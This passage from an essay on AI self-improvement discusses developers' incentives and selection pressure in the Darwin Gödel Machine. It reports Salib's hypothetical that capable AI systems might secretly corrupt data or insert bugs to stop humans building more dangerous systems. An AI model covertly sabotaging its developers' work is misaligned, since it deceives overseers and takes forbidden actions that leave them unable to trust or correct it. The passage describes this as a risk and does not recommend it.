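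For now, the decision to hold back is mainly up to developers. Salib observed in 2024 that leading American companies were pressing ahead despite calls for a pause, and that one of their main justifications was competition from China. Developers may behave differently once the risks are clearer or one of them has a larger lead.

Developers can also remove an agent's caution, even without meaning to. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that declined to edit itself would have no working children. The search might waste many attempts on it, but every later agent would descend from agents that had agreed to edit themselves. A developer who noticed the refusals could train them away. Salib imagines that capable systems might respond by secretly corrupting data or adding bugs to stop people from building something more dangerous. Such sabotage would be hard to distinguish from an agent protecting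 a bad goal.
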